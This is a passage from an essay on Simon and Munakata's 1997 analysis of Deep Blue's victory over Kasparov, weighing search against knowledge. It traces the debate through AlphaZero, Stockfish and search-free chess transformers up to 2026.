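Kasparov was similarly impressed after the rematch. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that in the second game the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". He meant a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's best players could find. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the move differently. Deep Blue had first preferred a queen move that won material, but that move's score fell as the search went on, because Kasparov would have got a lot in return.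 The bishop move kept the material without the drawbacks, and the search went deep enough to find all of this.

Deep Blue also spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three. Five times as much time adds about one ply of search, twice what the new hardware had added. The most admired move of the match therefore came partly from extra search unrelated to the improvements made since 1996. But Schaeffer and Plaat were just as impressed by how well the program weighed material against position, and the rule about rooks and pawns mattered in the same game. Search and knowledge both contributed, but one cannot tell from the move how much each did.

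Simon and Munakata's inference survives this objection in a weaker form. Deeper search can make play look knowledgeable, so such play is not enough to prove knowledge. But their argument also rests on the calculation of search depth. If depth had increased by only half a ply, the illusion of knowledge it creates should not have grown much either, and a large change in style would still need another cause.

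It is weaker because a small change in search depth can have a large effect on a single move. A program may search just far enough to find that it wins back the pawn, or stop just short and miss this, so an extra half ply can change a particular move while adding little to average strength. A few such moves could produce one brilliant game. To rule this out, someone would have had to run the 1996 evaluation function on the 1997 hardware and compare the results over many positions. Simon and Munakata had only six games and Benjamin and Campbell's claims about the program. The play was also uneven. Schaeffer and Plaat still saw "indecisive, planless" moves in the fourth game.

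### Brute force in the longer run

Seirawan thought that the match showed what a computer could do through "brute calculating ability", and considered a human defeat inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007. His view is compatible with Simon and Munakata's, because he was explaining how a machine could beat the world champion at all, while they were explaining why Deep Blue played better than it had 15 months earlier. Speed could account for most of Deep Blue's strength even if knowledge accounted for most of its improvement over those months.

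After the 1996 match, the team itself had talked much like Seirawan. Tan said, "This chess project is not AI". In his view, people call a problem AI until they understand it well enough to turn it into computation. Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". IBM's reluctance to speak of AI, which annoyed Simon and Munakata, was evidently more than a publicity decision. Campbell said that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that playing near the world champion's level would take 100 million positions a second.

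Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made the general case for computation two decades later. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but eventually holds them back, and that general methods that can use more and more computing power overtake them. His first example is Deep Blue, which he says beat Kasparov with "massive, deep search". He says the researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played.

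Sutton's view is compatible with Simon and Munakata's narrower claim, because he accepts that added knowledge always helps in the short term, and the time between the matches was short. He is less convincing when he calls Deep Blue's approach "simpler". Nielsen objects that the machine was a triumph of expert knowledge as well as search, and calls it a hybrid. Hsu's account supports Nielsen, because Hsu had come to believe that he could not win a match without the machine's thousands of hand-made features.

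But Sutton is right about the longer period. The selective, knowledge-heavy programs that Simon had favoured since the 1950s did not come close to the world championship, and the programs that did used special hardware to search millions of positions a second. Hsu made speed his second priority when he designed his last chip, but he still described speed as apparently a necessary condition.

Simon seems to have felt this too. The disappointment that Gobet reports fits Sutton's description of the losing side fairly well, although Sutton does not name Simon. It also makes "AI Lessons" look more optimistic than Simon was. His disappointment is consistent with believing that knowledge had made most of the difference since 1996, because the machine still searched billions of positions for every move.

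## What the authors concluded about AI, and how it has held up

### From chess to harder problems

Simon and Munakata thought their explanation of the match applied well beyond chess. They wrote that speed alone cannot solve complex problems, so a system also needs knowledge. They predicted that, given enough knowledge, recognition would gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main tool for building strong systems. They used "recognition" to mean noticing cues that bring to mind what one knows about a kind of situation, as a doctor might connect a rash with an illness.

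Few people in 1997 would have denied that speed must be combined with some knowledge. The prediction about recognition was much bolder, because chess programs had been relying less on it since the 1970s.

Simon and Munakata thought that recognising sights and sounds was perhaps the most demanding computing the human brain does. They also saw that programmers could not write by hand all the patterns a pattern-based system needs, especially if it had to keep absorbing new knowledge, so the machine would have to learn them. They mentioned several existing learning methods, including neural networks, whose connections adjust with experience, and genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. They did not say which they expected to work best. For Deep Blue, they wanted a system that could learn from published games and from its own analyses.

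Simon and Munakata were more tentative about parallel computing. It had already produced impressive results in speech recognition and vehicle steering, and they thought it might help with the hardest tasks. But AI had mostly used serial methods, which take one step at a time, partly because suitable parallel machines had not been available in its early days. Researchers also did not know how to divide up a task whose parts constantly depend on one another. Most of the brain's activity seems to be parallel, but they thought conscious reasoning was largely serial because it has to pass through short-term memory. Someone solving an integral, for example, tries one formula, checks whether it helps and then tries another.

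### Three levels of difficulty

To place chess among other tasks, Simon and Munakata borrowed a three-level scale from Munakata's 1996 note. Level I tasks are simple, level II moderately difficult and level III very difficult. Arithmetic, simple spelling checks and straightforward database searches belong at the bottom of level I. Most practical AI of the time, including expert systems, robotics and machine vision, ran from the top of level I through level II. (An expert system applies stored specialist knowledge to problems such as diagnosis.)

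Simon and Munakata put chess against grandmasters towards the top of level II. The rules of chess define the problem completely, but they thought that nobody could play it very well without sophisticated knowledge and selective search. They gave no examples of level III tasks. The closest they came was to remark that computers were still far behind people in "complex everyday environments".

The scale reflects what machines could do in 1997 more than how hard the tasks are. Robotics ranks no higher than chess because some robots already did useful work, but no one at the time could have come close to building a robot that could clear the table in a stranger's kitchen.

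The sidebar of promising applications covers general abilities, such as planning, prediction, control and machine learning, and fields from engineering and medicine to transport and finance. It includes autonomous vehicles for hazardous environments, machine-assisted operations and earthquake prediction. The list is too broad to serve as a forecast, and Simon and Munakata noted that some of the applications already existed.

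### Was Deep Blue AI at all?

Simon and Munakata complained that IBM avoided speaking of AI, but IBM had gone further and denied using it. On its website, IBM gave "no" as both the short and the long answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. McCarty (1997) quoted the page in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a message he sent to a mailing list for humanities scholars the day before the last game. IBM gave much the same reason as Deep Blue's builders had after the 1996 match, that imitating human thinking had not worked well. But on the same page IBM likened Deep Blue to a "turbocharged" expert system, and expert systems had come out of AI research.

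Taylor (1997), an AI researcher on the mailing list, answered two days later in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*: "Of course it's A.I." He pointed out that few problems had been so closely identified with the field since the 1950s, and asked people not to take the victory away now that AI had won.

Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, made the case at more length for a workshop held that July on the match. He thought IBM had confused AI with the imitation of human thought, which is only one part of it. Deep Blue's main method was alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, and AI researchers had developed both ideas in the 1950s for problems like chess. He argued that this method had as strong a claim to the name AI as any other technique.

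Korf's argument is stronger than Simon and Munakata's. They objected to IBM's account because it left out the machine's knowledge, so their argument depends on how much that knowledge mattered. Korf counted the search itself as AI, so his argument would hold even if speed explained nearly all of the machine's success. He was also less impressed by the opening book, which he called an important knowledge base but "simply a rote table of moves".

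Korf thought IBM made its denial because the term AI had become tainted, partly by the field's failure to keep its early promises. His example was the promise of a computer world chess champion within ten years, which he said people had made almost continuously since about 1960. This is awkward for Simon, who had made that promise in 1957, although Korf did not name him. Korf also blamed the field's boastful name and the tendency of successful branches, such as expert systems, to break away and leave AI with its failures.

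Robert Levinson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, agreed with IBM that Deep Blue should not be called AI, but for a different reason. He and his student Jeff Wilkinson wrote "Deep Blue is still an infant" for the same workshop. In a university news release, he praised the engineering and placed the machine somewhere on the scale of intelligence, but he said it was a long way from AI because it lacked "autonomy and adaptability". Simon and Munakata wanted much the same improvement, since a program that learned from its own games would be more adaptable, but they counted Deep Blue as AI even without it.

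Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written for the *New York Times*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake and called the machine "a little bit" intelligent. It had a great deal of knowledge about one very narrow subject, but it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

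McDermott rejected the common objection that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one simply comes to mind, and we call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it work through all 10,000, and we would call the process mechanical. This account of grandmaster skill is close to Simon's theory. McDermott's argument makes the contrast between human recognition and mechanical search less sharp than it looks, but it does not show that the two are equally efficient.

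John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named AI, cared most about efficiency. In 1989 he complained that Deep Thought needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. He returned to the point in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review for *Science*. Chess was supposed to give AI a simple case for studying general principles, as the fruit fly *Drosophila* had done for genetics, but he wrote that researchers had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding flies for racing.

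McCarthy described three habits of human players that he thought programs would need for harder problems. People discard unpromising moves without examining them. When a move has failed in one position, they reject it in similar ones unless something relevant has changed. They also divide the board into regions, study each one and then consider how the regions interact. He thought people would play almost as well on a board four times as wide, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation because he was sure that a program could reach champion level with far less.

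Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, went further. According to MIT News (1997), he said he would not be surprised if, a century later, an IBM 360 from the 1960s with the right software could beat any human at chess.

McCarthy and Simon wanted similar things from chess programs, but they judged Deep Blue differently. McCarthy thought its designers had replaced thought with computing power, while Simon and Munakata saw a machine becoming more knowledgeable and selective. McCarthy's description fits Deep Blue's ordinary 12-ply search better. In a *New York Times* article that McCarthy quotes, Simon conceded that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. He still thought that Deep Blue combined the two, as people do, but in different proportions.

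*Communications of the ACM* seems to have published no article replying to the commentary that year. dblp's index of the magazine, *Communications of the ACM (CACM), Volume 40, 1997*, lists none from September to December, but it leaves out the letters column.

### Programs that learned the game

Simon and Munakata's call for learning held up very well, though the best early evidence came from Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had managed to write good rules for judging a Go position, so a program had to learn them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained its program AlphaGo on databases of games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Simon and Munakata had recommended two similar sources of learning for Deep Blue.

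DeepMind then applied the method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, which started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The probabilities guide the search, and the estimate replaces a hand-written evaluation function.

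The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program explores many possible continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good results so far and that it has not yet tried often. The program tends to play the moves it has explored most.

AlphaZero began with random play. As it played against itself, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

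(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises bad predictions. **π** gives the share of the search spent on each move, and **p** gives the network's probability for each move. The second term therefore trains the network to suggest immediately the moves that it would otherwise have found only by searching. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

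AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also found the 12 most popular human openings without being given an opening book.

AlphaZero was the kind of program Simon and Munakata had hoped for, with learned patterns and a much more selective search. Silver and colleagues call the search arguably more "human-like" and trace the idea to Shannon. But AlphaZero still examined 4.8 million positions in a minute, thousands of times the 1,000 branches that Simon and Munakata allowed a human player.

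Although AlphaZero examined fewer positions, it still needed a lot of computation. It played the match on four of Google's specialised chips, but DeepMind had used 5,000 to generate its practice games and another 64 to train the network. Simon and Munakata had said that pattern recognition was computationally demanding, but nothing in the commentary suggests that they expected learning on this scale. Parallel computing, which they had treated as one possibility for the hardest tasks, proved essential to learning chess this way.

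### How much search remains

Stockfish's developers also adopted neural evaluation, but kept their fast alpha-beta search. They first trained their network on scores from an older Stockfish that used human-written evaluation rules, and later added data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16.1. Programmers had refined that kind of evaluation for decades, so its removal is good evidence for Simon and Munakata's view that machines should learn their patterns.

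The newest versions do not support the other half of their forecast. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second, over twice as many as Deep Blue. It searches more selectively than the old brute-force programs, cutting short lines that look unpromising and following promising ones further. But it uses recognition alongside speed, not in place of it, and it still beats Leela, its more selective rival. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a leading rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. That gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 77 per cent. Stockfish 19 has since gained up to 44 points in tests against version 18.

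Removing search completely is a harder test of recognition. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to play chess this way. They took ten million games played by people online and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these scores. To play, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without considering any replies.

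The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Fast games also favor a player that needs no time to think, so the higher rating does not show that the network would match grandmasters in a slow game.

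Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs with and without search. The ratings below can be compared with one another but not with human ratings. Each "simulation" is one run through a possible continuation.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| DeepMind's 270-million network | 2299 | – |
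| Stockfish 16 | – | 2935 (1.5 seconds per position) |

Four hundred simulations is a search of roughly human size, well below Simon and Munakata's limit of 1,000 branches. With it, Leela came within 80 points of Stockfish running for a second and a half. This supports Simon and Munakata's account of how good players can choose strong moves after examining very few. Recognition had made search far more efficient, but search was still necessary. The 400 simulations added 440 points to Leela's rating, giving it an expected score of about 93 per cent against the version without search.

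Later networks are better at recognising patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes a network that identifies a fortress, an arrangement in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Search has trouble with fortresses because the stronger side can keep making moves without getting anywhere. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied another Leela network, which plays at grandmaster level using only its initial assessment of which moves are good. In the paper's test, it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. That rating is well below grandmaster standard, so those games alone don't show that the network plays at grandmaster level.

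These players choose moves by recognition, without search, but only after training that depended on an enormous amount of search. DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's searches, and Leela's learned from games played using search. Simon and Munakata had recommended learning from a machine's "own analyses", which describes this training quite well, but they did not discuss how much computation it would take.

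McCarthy was right that champion-level chess did not need Deep Blue's computing power. Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. His view of Go has held up less well. He thought dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary", but AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human without anyone programming it to do that. Minsky's prediction about the IBM 360 has 71 years left.

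### The hardest tasks in 2026

Simon and Munakata were right in 1997 that computers lagged far behind people outside well-defined problems. By late 2026, this is no longer true of much of the work people do with language and software. General-purpose AI models can hold a conversation, write large programs and settle old mathematical questions. They learned these abilities mainly from huge amounts of data on parallel hardware, but they often work through a hard problem one written step at a time. This resembles the mix of parallel recognition and serial reasoning that Simon and Munakata saw in people.

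The three levels have held up less well, because AI did not progress through them in order. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. Newer models may have done so since, but language models were already useful for many open-ended tasks when they still played chess, a level II task, far worse than Deep Blue.
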